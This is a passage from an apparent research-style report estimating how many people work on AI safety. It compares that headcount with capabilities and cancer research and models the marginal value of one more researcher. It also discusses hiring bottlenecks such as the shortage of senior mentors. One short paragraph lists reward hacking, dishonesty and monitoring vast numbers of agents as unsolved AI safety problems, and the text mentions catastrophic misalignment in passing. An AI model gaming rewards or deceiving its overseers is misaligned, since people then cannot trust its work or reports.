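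The errors in the two counts are probably not independent. An analyst who likes broad definitions will probably apply them to both fields, so both counts will be high and the errors will partly cancel in the ratio. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the two counts, the interval is about 8 to 107. Work that could belong to either field has the opposite effect. Moving people who train models on human feedback from safety to capabilities lowers one count and raises the other, and both changes move the ratio in the same direction. With a correlation of −0.5, the interval is about 3 to 245.

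Much of the interval's width in this example comes from not having chosen a definition. If we compare only technical safety staff (600–900) with frontier laboratory staff (4,000–15,000) and treat both ranges as 90% intervals, the median is 11 laboratory staff per safety staff member, with an interval of about 5 to 21. That interval is probably too narrow because both ranges depend on guesses, but choosing a definition clearly removes more uncertainty than counting the same people more carefully.

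### Whether the gap is growing

If two fields grow at steady rates, the time the ratio takes to double is:

ln 2 ÷ [ln(1 + capabilities growth) − ln(1 + safety growth)]

McAleese's fitted curve shows technical safety staff growing 21% a year, and the commenter's range for capabilities staff was 30% to 40%. If capabilities staff grew 35% a year, the ratio of capabilities to safety staff would double in a little over six years. The doubling time would be very different at other growth rates.

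| Comparison | Safety growth per year | Capabilities or AI growth per year | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter's low figure | 21% | 30% | Doubles in 9.7 years |
| Middle of the commenter's range | 21% | 35% | Doubles in 6.3 years |
| Commenter's high figure | 21% | 40% | Doubles in 4.8 years |
| Technical safety staff and all frontier laboratory staff | 30% | 80% | Doubles in 2.1 years |
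| Highest estimate for safety staff | 44% | 35% | Halves in 10.7 years |
| Safety papers and AI papers | 33% | 9% | Halves in 3.5 years |

The gap may therefore be growing at the laboratories while it shrinks in published research. The three conferences in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* had about 300 other papers for every safety paper in 2019, which matches the popular ratio of 300 to 1. In 2026, the ratio was 11 to 1 at ICLR and ICML, the two conferences that had already taken place.

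Both trends can be real. The laboratories have hired thousands of people, while many academics have started to study the safety of language models without joining a safety organisation. Some authors may also now describe as safety work what they would once have called robustness, in which case the paper ratio has fallen faster than the work itself has changed. The 80% for laboratories covers all staff, not only researchers.

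Growth also varies a lot by country. According to ETO, the annual number of AI safety articles grew by 66% in the United States, 139% in Germany and 365% in China between 2019 and 2024. That is about 11%, 19% and 36% a year. A list that covers American organisations well and Chinese ones badly could easily miss some of the fastest growth in the field.

The State of AI cites an even higher growth rate for capabilities, from CBRE, a property company that also studies where technology workers live. CBRE found 751,000 people with AI skills in the United States and Canada in June 2026, up 45% in a year. If capabilities research grew that fast and safety grew at 21%, the ratio between them would double in less than four years. But CBRE relied on LinkedIn profiles, and its number rises whenever someone adds an AI skill to their profile, even if their job stays the same, so it is weak evidence about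 the growth of capabilities research.

None of these rates is reliable enough to extrapolate for a decade. A laboratory with 3,000 employees that grew by 80% a year would have more than a million employees after ten years.

### Comparisons with other causes

Qureshi compares the few thousand people working on the main risks from advanced AI with the staff of two large organisations. She says the Nature Conservancy, an American environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees and the World Health Organization has over 8,000. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* repeats the comparison with the Nature Conservancy and adds that not all of the few thousand people work specifically on the danger of AI systems seeking power.

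The comparison supports the claim that far more people work on the environment or public health than on AI risk, since a single organisation in each area is about as large as the whole AI risk field or larger. It is poor evidence about how many people do research. Conservation charity staff look after land and raise money, and health agency staff advise governments and respond to outbreaks. Most of them wouldn't count as researchers under the OECD's rules.

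The counts also follow different rules. The AI safety count is meant to include only people who focus on the risks, while the other two include everyone on the payroll. Under the payroll rule, all of Anthropic's staff could count towards AI safety, because it describes itself as a safety company. Adding the 2,000 staff it had on LinkedIn in August 2025 would more than double McAleese's count of 1,100, although many of those staff were making Anthropic's models more capable or selling them.

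A commenter on McAleese's post compared his count with green jobs, which gives a more extreme ratio. The United Kingdom had an estimated 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in 2023, or 628 for every person in his count. The commenter also cited 16.2 million renewable energy jobs worldwide, which would make the ratio almost 15,000 to 1.

Those jobs are mostly a different kind of work. The British figure uses an industry approach, which counts people by what their employer does, so a recycling company's driver and accountant can both count. Someone who installs solar panels is reducing emissions, but with technology that other people have already developed. The nearest equivalent in AI would include everyone who installs security software, moderates content or checks the output of an AI system at work. CSET's older definition of the AI workforce, which covers 28 million Americans, is that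 broad.

McAleese replied that it was hard to choose a comparison because projects vary so much. His two extremes were the Apollo programme, with about 400,000 people, and the law of gravitation, with one.

None of these comparisons includes a count of researchers on climate change, pandemic preparedness or nuclear risk. Official statistics can't easily provide one, for the same reason they can't for cancer. The Frascati categories would put a climate modeller under natural sciences, a battery researcher probably under engineering, and someone who studies carbon taxes under social sciences. An analyst could estimate the size of climate research from papers and grants, but would first have to decide whether to include the battery researcher.

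Pandemic preparedness, like AI safety, can be defined narrowly or broadly. A narrow definition might include only work on pandemics that could kill a large part of humanity, while a broad one might include all research on vaccines and infectious disease. Comparing broadly defined pandemic preparedness with narrowly defined AI safety would repeat the mistake in the 300 to 1 ratio. For nuclear risk, an organisational count might work better than a publication count, because much of the work is policy and diplomacy. It would have to exclude people who design reactors or maintain weapons, even though some of them spend part of their time preventing accidents.

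## Does one more person do more good in a smaller field?

AI safety in the narrow sense has roughly one person for every hundred in cancer research. That ratio alone doesn't support the popular claim that a newcomer would do about 100 times as much good in AI safety. The difference also depends on how quickly each extra person's contribution shrinks as a field grows, and on how much good would come from progress in each field.

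### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The argument rests on a framework for comparing causes that Coefficient Giving first created. 80,000 Hours developed it further with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. Its purpose is to estimate marginal value, the good that one more person would do, which can differ greatly from the average for people already in the field. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, marginal value is the product of three factors:

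- **Scale:** how much good it would do to solve the whole problem
- **Solvability, or tractability:** what fraction of the remaining problem we would expect to solve by doubling the direct effort
- **Neglectedness:** how few people or dollars the problem already receives

Written as ratios, the intermediate terms cancel:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

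Suppose 1,000 people work on a problem, solving it would save a million lives, and doubling the number of people would solve 10% of it. One more person would increase the field by 0.1%. If each added person contributed equally, that person would solve 0.01% of the problem and save 100 lives.

Solvability was a qualitative score until 80,000 Hours replaced it with the present definition, according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. This made the scores easier to debate, because people who disagree can each say what they think a doubling would achieve.

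The scores are logarithmic, with two points for every factor of ten. A problem with 1,000 full-time staff gets 6 points for neglectedness, and one with 100,000 gets 2. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking if the total scores differ by at least 4 points, and treats a difference of 3 or less as a close call. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the charity's 2016 scores implied that work on AI risk was over a thousand times more promising than work on health in developing countries. 80,000 Hours says that some of its scores imply differences of 10,000 times, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large.

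### Why returns might be logarithmic

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) and a companion essay give the most detailed argument for a specific rate of diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt assumed that a field contains many separate problems, that their difficulty varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems aren't generally more valuable.

A field might have ten problems that take one person-year each, ten that take ten person-years each and ten that take a hundred. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten take 10 person-years in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Progress therefore depends on the proportional increase in total effort, with each roughly tenfold increase solving ten more problems.

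Researchers don't need to know which problems are easiest for this to be roughly true. Cotton-Barratt also considered a field that works on every problem at once because nobody knows anything about them. In one example with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, doubling resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units divided the marginal return by about 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the same doubling divided it by 1.9. He doubted that the difference mattered much in practice, because answers in a real field usually raise new questions.

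If a field with N people has a value of k × ln N, where k is a constant for that field, then:

- one more person adds k × ln((N + 1) ÷ N), which is almost exactly k ÷ N
- doubling the field adds k × ln 2, or about 0.69k

In the earlier example, the extra person would save about 144 lives instead of 100, because the first people in a doubling contribute more than the last.

Now compare field A, which has 2,000 people, with field B, which has 200,000. The units of value are arbitrary.

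| | Field A | Field B, if doubling it is worth the same | Field B, if doubling it is worth 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Value of doubling the field | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| k | 144 | 144 | 14,427 |
| Added by one more person | 0.072 | 0.00072 | 0.072 |

An extra person does 100 times as much good in A as in B only if doubling either field is worth the same. If doubling B is worth 100 times as much as doubling A, an extra person does the same amount of good in either field.

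These figures are for one person. Suppose 2,000 people left B for A. If doubling A were worth as much as doubling B, A would gain 100 units and B would lose about 1.5. But if doubling B were worth 100 times as much, B would lose 145 units and the move would do more harm than good, even though the first person to leave would make almost no difference.

If returns are logarithmic, it's also best to divide people in proportion to each field's k. So someone who thinks a newcomer does 100 times as much good in A as in B must think that A and B should each have 101,000 people. If that seems absurd for two particular fields, then probably either doubling one isn't as valuable as doubling the other, or their returns aren't logarithmic.

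Knowledge comes from all past work, but N counts only the people working now. If A has grown by 30% a year and B by 3%, A has accumulated about 7,600 person-years and B about 6.8 million. An extra year of work then increases A's total by a proportion nearly 900 times as large as B's. But later arrivals in A also catch up sooner, so the benefit of that extra year halves every 2.6 years, compared with every 23 years in B. If both fields keep growing at these rates and a benefit counts equally whenever it comes, the two effects cancel and A's advantage is again exactly 100, so dividing by the current headcount is a better shortcut than it first appears.

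### What changes if AI safety has 3,000 people

If the value of doubling the field stays the same, counting 3,000 AI safety staff instead of 1,100 reduces what one more person adds by 63%. If doubling AI safety is worth the same as doubling a cancer field of 150,000, one more person adds 50 times as much in AI safety as in cancer research, down from 136 times with the smaller headcount. On 80,000 Hours' scale, the difference falls from 4.3 points to 3.4. If nothing else separates the two fields, the larger headcount therefore takes the difference below the charity's threshold for reasonable confidence.

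It may be wrong to keep the value of doubling fixed, though, because doubling a field of 3,000 means adding 3,000 people, not 1,100. Someone may have estimated the original value from what another 1,100 people could do, such as which projects they would start. If that judgement was sound, learning that the field already had 1,900 more people doesn't change it. In that case, k must rise by a factor of 2.2 so that 1,100 more people still achieve the same amount, and the marginal person's contribution falls by only 19%.

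So the better headcount matters a lot to someone who estimates the value of one more person from the size of the field, but much less to someone who already knows what new people would do.

### How well the assumption holds

Logarithmic returns are only one possibility. The table compares a newcomer's contribution in A and B under four formulas, with the same constant c for both fields.

| Value of a field with N people | Added by one more person | Advantage of A over B |
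|---|---|---|
| c × N (no diminishing returns) | c | none |
| c × √N | c ÷ (2√N) | 10 times |
| c × ln N | c ÷ N | 100 times |
| A fixed maximum minus c ÷ N | c ÷ N² | 10,000 times |

The choice of formula matters much less if the value of doubling a field is known. If doubling a field of N people is worth D, one more person adds about 1.4 × D ÷ N with logarithmic returns and 1.2 × D ÷ N with square-root returns. Most of the disagreement about which curve to use is about whether doubling a large field achieves more than doubling a small one.

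The square root is relevant because AI safety is a young field. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but closer to the square root in new ones. Cotton-Barratt questioned whether the number of first-rate contributors was a good measure of progress. If the pattern is right, newcomers still have an advantage in a small new field, but a smaller one than the usual argument suggests.

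In very small fields, returns may even increase for a while. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius describes looking into the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, problems that almost nobody worked on. He first saw this neglect as an advantage, then realised that the first person must also do the work of getting started, such as learning a subject that no one has written about. The second person can read what the first wrote. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales, but expects this more often within organisations than across whole problems. AI safety as a whole is probably past this stage, though a subfield with three researchers may not be.

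Another argument for increasing returns applies to work that is worthless until it is complete. A campaign that wins 49% of a parliament's votes changes no law, and a vaccine that is 90% developed protects nobody. Some critics of neglectedness think the same is true of making advanced AI safe. The usual reply is that nobody knows in advance how much work a problem needs. If a problem is as likely to need 100 to 1,000 person-years as 1,000 to 10,000, each tenfold increase in effort adds the same chance of success, so expected returns are logarithmic even when actual progress comes all at once. This reply fails when people know how much work is needed. For example, a campaigner who needs one more vote should value the next supporter far more than the previous one.

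Returns could also diminish faster than logarithmically. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a model in which some lines of inquiry are many orders of magnitude more promising than others. If people can roughly tell which are best and pursue those first, total progress approaches a ceiling. The model is about reasoning effort, but a research field with a few excellent ideas and many poor ones could behave similarly. The curve looks much like a logarithm over a wide range, so the ceiling might not be apparent from a field's past record.

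### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence on returns to research is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and two other economists. It compared progress in several industries with the number of people doing the research. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

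These results show sharply diminishing returns if progress is measured as percentage growth. But a modern chip has about a million times as many transistors as one from the early 1970s, so the number of transistors added per researcher has grown by a factor of tens of thousands. Bloom and colleagues had good reason to use percentages, since economic growth is measured as a percentage, but someone who wants to do good usually cares about absolute amounts, such as how many more people survive.

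Their medical results are more useful because they measure years of life saved. In the mid-1980s, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with a gain of more than eight years of life for every 100,000 people. By 2006 the gain was about one year. For breast cancer, it fell from around 16 years to less than one.

Logarithmic returns would predict an eightfold fall in productivity per trial if the number of trials had grown eightfold while total progress stayed steady. But trials are an imperfect measure of effort, because their number grew much faster than the number of cancer papers in general, so productivity per paper fell far less. Survival also depends on screening, smoking and access to treatment, and a trial published in 2006 could save lives for decades.

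Newly approved drugs fit the same pattern. Cotton-Barratt notes that their number in the United States has grown roughly linearly while research spending has grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this, but so would stricter regulation, and he acknowledges that other causes may be involved.

The evidence makes it reasonable to expect strongly diminishing returns in medicine. It is only weak evidence about AI safety, because that field has no agreed measure of output to divide by the number of researchers.

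### Does a small field stay small for a good reason?

A low headcount is weaker evidence of an opportunity if other people choose sensibly. Suppose everyone who allocated money and staff had the same values, understood diminishing returns and was well informed. They would move resources to the best opportunities until an extra person did the same amount of good in every field that had any staff. Headcounts would then be no help in choosing between those fields, and a field would be empty only if its first worker would do no more good than an extra person elsewhere.

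Few people think the world works this well, but the criticism still applies in part, because a field may be small for a reason that funders and scientists know and the newcomer doesn't. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is useful only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. Its main example of a bad reason is that society undervalues the interests of future generations. Someone who cares about those interests more than most people should expect to find good opportunities that others have left.

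Another criticism is that the framework is redundant. The terms cancel, so anyone who can fill in all three factors must already be able to estimate what an extra person would achieve, and has no need to count the people in the field. Defenders answer that it is sometimes easier to judge each factor separately. For example, someone may have no idea what another $1,000 would do for AI safety but some idea of what twice as many researchers could do. This is a fair reason to use headcounts when choosing which fields to examine closely, but not to rely on them after looking at the actual projects.

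The result also depends on how narrowly people define the problem. If the problem is the poverty of one person whom no charity helps, it is completely neglected, but helping her does no more good than helping her equally poor neighbour. To limit this effect, 80,000 Hours says that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. An argument breaks this rule if it multiplies all the harm AI could do, including bias and job losses, by the neglectedness of a field that works only on extinction risk.

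Work with other aims can also help solve a problem. Most progress against ageing probably comes from ordinary biomedical research rather than the few institutes that study ageing directly. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, then lowers the solvability score because others may already have tried the promising ideas. For AI safety, this would mean not counting product engineers who make models more reliable, but assuming that doubling the safety staff would solve less of the problem.

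Finally, personal fit matters. 80,000 Hours says that the best performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median, and it allows up to four points for personal fit, equal to a factor of 100. If someone would be an outstanding cancer biologist but a mediocre AI safety researcher, the difference in fit could cancel the entire advantage of AI safety's smaller headcount.

### Why the market might produce the gap

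AI safety may be a small field partly because companies have too little financial incentive to fund it. A company that makes its model more capable can charge customers for the improvement. If it makes a catastrophe less likely, most of the benefit goes to people who will never pay the company for it. Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $100 million and prevent $1 billion of expected harm, of which the company would bear 5%. Society would gain a net $900 million, but the company would lose $50 million.

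The problem is worst for the largest harms. A company worth $100 billion can't pay for a $10 trillion disaster, so its owners would bear at most 1% of the loss. As with basic research, competitors can also use published safety research without sharing the cost.

Companies capture some of the gains from safety, because customers want models that follow instructions and don't leak their data, and because scandals are expensive. 80,000 Hours points out that developers still struggle to control how their models behave, despite a strong profit motive. That suggests some of the remaining problems are technically hard as well as underfunded. Qureshi makes the narrower claim that existing incentives don't necessarily favour work on the most serious risks, which seems right.

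Medical research has the same weakness. A drug company earns little from treating malaria in people who can't afford the drug. But patents let companies profit from many other discoveries, and for decades governments and charities have funded research companies neglect. Governments and charities probably support about two thirds of the world's cancer researchers. AI safety has no comparable system of public funding, which could explain much of the gap even if the two fields deserved equal support.

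The market explanation could be true even if most experts also think catastrophe is unlikely, and either would lead to a small field. The two explanations differ on how companies would staff safety work. If the market explanation is right, companies would have plenty of staff for safety problems that customers notice and few for rare disasters that would mostly harm outsiders. Companies could test this by publishing how many safety staff do each type of work.

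### The case for medicine

The strongest argument for medical research is that the problem certainly exists and researchers can tell whether they are making progress. In the 2013 data that 80,000 Hours uses, cancer accounted for about 8% of the world's ill health and malaria for 2.7%. A trial can show within a few years whether a treatment works, and doctors can use an effective treatment whatever happens in AI.

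Past returns to medical research also seem high. In an illustration by Cotton-Barratt, healthy life expectancy rises by six months each decade, or 0.6 months a year. Across 8.1 billion people, that adds about 400 million years of healthy life each year. Divided among a million medical researchers, this is about 400 years for each researcher's year of work.

The real figure must be lower, because sanitation, income and ordinary medical care also extend lives. If research accounts for a tenth of the gain, each researcher still adds 40 healthy years. Others would have made many of the discoveries later, so an extra researcher mostly makes them happen sooner. But if a career produced even a small fraction of this benefit, it would be hard to call it a poor use of talent just because the field is crowded.

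AI safety researchers can't make a similar calculation. They may be working on a danger that never appears, or on methods that won't apply to future systems. Some of their work may do harm by making AI more capable sooner. Doubt about whether a project will help or harm reduces its expected value, but usually by less than people suppose. If a project has a 60% chance of doing some good, a 15% chance of doing equal harm and a 25% chance of doing nothing, its expected value is 45% of what it would be if success were certain. The expected harm would have to offset about 99% of the expected good to cancel a hundredfold advantage.

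### The case from the stakes of AI

The argument for AI safety is that the potential loss is so large that reducing the risk slightly could be worth more than great progress against a disease. 80,000 Hours reports that hundreds of AI scientists and other prominent people signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Qureshi adds that the transition to advanced AI could be so fast that institutions would have little time to respond.

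In 80,000 Hours' scoring system, curing cancer scores about the same as reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1%. If AI poses a risk of that size, the two problems have equal scale. If doubling either field would also solve the same share of its problem, one more person would do about 94 times as much good in AI safety as in cancer research, which is the ratio of the headcounts on the best estimates. Under the same assumption about doubling, one more person would do equal good in either field if the risk from AI were roughly 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

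That conversion gives great weight to future generations, but the calculation can also be done for only the people alive now. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, or 300 million over 30 years. In a population of 8.1 billion, a 3.7% risk of extinction means the same number of expected deaths. After accounting for AI safety's smaller headcount, one more person would do equal good in either field if the risk were about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% therefore doesn't need to care about future generations to prefer AI safety, unless doubling that field would solve less than 1/25 as large a share of its problem as doubling cancer research would.

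AI safety may be harder to make progress on, but *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that a hundredfold difference in tractability is a surprisingly strong claim. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort might solve 10% of a problem of ordinary difficulty. If a problem were ten times less tractable, solving 10% of it would take a thousand times the resources. The argument allows for exceptions when nobody has a feasible plan, and some critics would say this is true of AI safety.

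*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more hopeful, but it lists adversarial robustness, dishonesty and reward hacking among the problems that remain unsolved, and adds the newer task of monitoring vast numbers of agents. People can work on these problems now. The paper also disputes the claim that current alignment is good enough to leave the rest to automated researchers. If that claim were true, additional people would be much less useful.

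Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, don't think such a large risk is credible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that advanced AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and high-risk uses face extra scrutiny. This would give people time to notice and correct failures. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and would put more effort into making society resilient to accidents and misuse. They have also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

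If they are right about the pace, work on catastrophic misalignment is worth much less than the calculations above suggest, although work on ordinary failures could be worth more. Their objection to the probabilities is harder to apply to a career choice, because an unreliable estimate isn't necessarily a low one, and someone who declines to give a number still has to choose a field. But the objection is a good reason to distrust a conclusion that depends on whether a risk is 1 in 2,500 or 1 in 100,000, since no method can distinguish between those two probabilities.

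### Where the capabilities headcount comes in

None of these calculations uses the number of AI capabilities researchers. Capabilities and safety research affect each other, so capabilities research isn't a rival cause the way cancer research is. Even if there are 11 or 300 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, that doesn't by itself mean that a newcomer to safety does 11 or 300 times as much good.

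The number of people working on AI capabilities may matter because it affects how much time safety researchers have. If 2,000 safety researchers have ten years before dangerous systems arrive, they can do 20,000 person-years of work. If faster capabilities research halves that time, they can do only 10,000. With logarithmic returns, the loss is the same as if half of them had left at the start.

If the deadline is five years away instead of ten, each year of a newcomer's work makes up twice as large a share of the total, 1 part in 10,000 instead of 1 in 20,000. But the newcomer has half as many years to work, so their whole contribution is still 1 part in 2,000. A shorter deadline is a reason to start sooner, but it raises the value of joining only if it also makes the danger greater or easier to reduce.

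Someone who leaves a frontier laboratory's capabilities team to work on safety adds to the safety field and may slightly slow capabilities research. About 1,600 people work in safety, and the laboratories have about 7,700 research and engineering staff. If progress were proportional to staff and the company didn't replace the person, the slowdown in capabilities would be about a fifth as large as the gain in safety. The slowdown is likely to be much smaller, because the company probably would replace them and progress also depends on computing power.

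Slowing capabilities research also has downsides, because better AI systems can help with safety research and might speed up medicine. Qureshi mentions researchers who think AI could compress a century of progress into a decade. If more advanced AI would eventually prevent just 10% of cancer deaths, each year of delay would lead to about a million more deaths. A year's delay would save as many people now alive if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.012 percentage points. By this measure, the delay is worth it if a year of extra safety work could reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, but not if the entire risk is below 0.01%.

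## How many AI safety researchers would be enough, and what limits their number

Each extra person in AI safety probably adds less than the one before, so at some size the next person would do more good elsewhere. After Hilton published his estimate of 400 people in January 2023, a reader called Sanjay asked roughly where that point was. He suspected that 80,000 Hours wanted many more people in the field, but he couldn't tell whether it wanted 500 or 500,000. Growing from 400 people to 500 would lower the field's score on the charity's neglectedness scale by 0.2 points, and growing to 500,000 would lower it by 6.2.

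McAleese replied in October 2025 that a few thousand FTE seemed like the minimum, judging by what similar problems had needed in the past.

### What four large projects needed

McAleese chose projects that were technical, fairly recent and focused on one challenge. He got the numbers from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough.

| Project | Years | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine | 2020 | 2,000 researchers, plus 3,000 FTE in manufacturing and logistics |
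| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | 3,000 researchers at about 20 main centres |
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor | Since 2006 | 2,000 engineers and scientists, 5,000 FTE in total |
| CERN and its Large Hadron Collider | Since 1994 | 3,000 researchers on site, 15,000 collaborators worldwide |

The headcounts are similar, but the amounts of work differ greatly. Two thousand vaccine researchers did at most 2,000 person-years of work in 2020. If 3,000 people worked on the genome for all 13 years, they did 39,000 person-years. The vaccine researchers could also build on decades of earlier work by people who aren't in the table.

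These projects had clear goals, too. Geneticists knew what a complete sequence would look like, and a trial could show whether the vaccine worked. AI safety researchers don't agree on a test that would show a very capable system to be safe. The list also leaves out large efforts that are still far from their goal, except for ITER, which is under construction. Cancer research, for example, has about 150,000 FTE, and that has not been enough to solve cancer.

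McAleese concluded from the projects that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. That seems right, but the projects are much weaker evidence that a few thousand would be enough for AI safety. One commenter replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. That is a good reason to aim high if the danger is real, but it doesn't give an upper limit.

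If "a few thousand" means 3,000, when the field reaches it depends on who is counted. The 1,100 people in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* would grow to 3,000 by early 2030 at 26% a year, or by mid-2028 at 44%. Starting from 1,600, which allows for people the list missed, the field would reach 3,000 by mid-2028 at the lower rate or mid-2027 at the higher one. But McAleese's examples mostly count scientists and engineers, and the 604 technical staff on his list would reach 3,000 only in early 2034 at his fitted growth rate of 21%. If Qureshi was right that a few thousand people already worked on the main risks in February 2026, the field has already met the minimum.

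### A third of the budget

Some researchers have instead set a target as a share of AI research. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio and colleagues, calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. If a third of the money pays for a third of the researchers, the number of people this target implies depends on which companies and funders are included.

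| Staff included | Total | A third |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff at frontier laboratories | 7,700 | 2,600 |
| Machine-learning researchers and engineers | 250,000 | 83,000 |
| People who publish on AI | 800,000 | 267,000 |

The first row is close to McAleese's minimum, although his figure covers the whole field, not just the laboratories. If the laboratories now have about 300 safety staff, they would need almost nine times as many to reach the first row's figure. The other rows are nearer to Sanjay's 500,000 than to his 500. They would make sense only if AI safety is defined broadly, which fits the call's mention of ethical use.

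If an AI company spent a third of its research budget on safety, safety researchers might not make up a third of its research staff, because much of the budget goes on computing power, which safety and capabilities researchers may need in different amounts. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research and has 2,000 researchers, who each cost $1 million in pay and $4 million in compute. At that cost per person, a third of the budget would pay for 667 safety researchers. If safety researchers needed only half as much compute, each would cost $3 million and the same money would pay for 1,111. The remaining $6.7 billion would pay for 1,333 capabilities researchers, so safety researchers would make up 45% of the research staff.

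A target set as a share of research staff also rises as the industry grows. If the laboratories' research staff grew by 80% in a year, the target of 2,600 would become almost 4,700. That increase would make sense if the amount of safety work needed depends on how much new technology companies build, but less sense if safety is a fixed set of problems that need solving only once.

### Researchers want more safety work, but how much more?

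In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed AI researchers who had papers at NeurIPS or ICML. In the results, published in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016.

Some of the increase may come from a change in how the surveys defined safety research. The 2016 survey described it as work mainly aimed at reducing risks beyond what better capabilities would achieve anyway, and gave existential risk as one example. The later survey described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Engineers with no interest in existential risk could easily want more of this kind of research. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the definitions might explain the difference.

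Only 17% of the 3,030 people Zhang and colleagues contacted answered any of the survey. If 68% of those who answered wanted more priority for safety but only 40% of the others did, the figure for everyone contacted would be 45%. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were less cited and more likely to be academics than non-respondents, but saw no sign of serious bias. The survey took place three years before ChatGPT came out, so opinion today could be quite different.

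Even a perfect survey of this kind wouldn't answer Sanjay's question, because someone who thought the field should have 500 people and someone who thought it should have 500,000 could both have said "more" in 2019. It would be better to ask respondents what share of AI research should go to safety, and to give them the current share as a starting point.

### How a field can reject thousands and still lack people

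AI safety has plenty of applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 research fellowship. An automated screen removed 212 people, and scoring by language models then removed most of the rest. Mentors considered the remaining 804 and ranked 189, of whom 126 received offers. That is 5.7% of all applicants, and many other fellowships accept fewer than 3%.

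Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. The estimate probably counts some people twice, because fellows often do more than one programme.

Employers nevertheless say they can't find the people they need. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the main bottleneck was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise others. An organisation with money for ten more junior staff may have nobody to check their work, so it rejects promising applicants who would need a year of help. BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reached a similar conclusion from conversations with more than ten hiring managers, who mostly wanted people able to lead work independently.

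Suppose the field has 200 senior researchers, and each can supervise three juniors who need three years to become independent. The field can then train 600 juniors at a time, but only 200 places open each year. If 1,800 fellows want a place, 1,600 won't get one, and more money for junior salaries won't help. The shortage would ease as juniors gained experience. If half of the 200 who finish each year became supervisors, they could take on 300 more juniors.

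Fast growth is enough to cause this problem. In a field that grows by 26% a year, at most 31% of the people can have worked there for at least five years. The maximum is 16% at 44% annual growth, compared with 86% in a mature field that grows by 3%. Experienced people can also move in from other fields, but they may need time to learn the subject before they can supervise anyone.

MATS's acceptance rate for mentors complicates this explanation. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, the programme accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Many people are apparently willing to mentor, so MATS may lack mentors it considers good enough, or the money and space to use more of them. The acceptance rate for fellows also fell, from 33% in 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025.

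Because hiring mistakes can do serious damage, employers rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust. This makes sense for each employer, but it keeps out good candidates who don't know anyone the employer trusts. It is also hard to predict who will do well. Thomas-Walters describes how a senior researcher later assessed 60 junior safety researchers. The two who did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". A programme that accepts one applicant in twenty will probably reject many people who would have been as good as those it accepts.

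### The other shortages

The field also lacks people who make research possible without doing it themselves. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) lists research managers, executives, founders and people who build up the field. Research managers help researchers plan and finish their work, and don't need to be great researchers. Most people who want to work on AI safety would rather do research. Leading an organisation often brings no more pay or status than research does, which is unusual outside this field.

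As with research posts, a vacancy in operations, which covers work such as hiring, contracts and budgets, can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable. Employers want someone who has run a growing organisation and also understands AI safety, but they mostly find experienced people who don't know the field or committed people with little experience. A good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers, so leaving the post unfilled can also limit the number of researchers.

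Only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on grants for AI safety, and together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If 45 people distributed $300 million, each would be responsible for almost $7 million a year. Some of these grantmakers say they leave good opportunities unfunded because nobody has time to examine them. More money could make this backlog worse, since someone would have to decide how to spend it.

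The evidence for these shortages varies in quality. Grantmakers themselves say they are overstretched. The belief that the field lacks founders rests mainly on anecdotes, and there is little recent public information about what policy organisations need. Much of the other evidence comes from MATS, which has an interest in showing that the field needs more training. Its interviews may still be accurate, but a survey of vacancies that stay open for six months would be more convincing.

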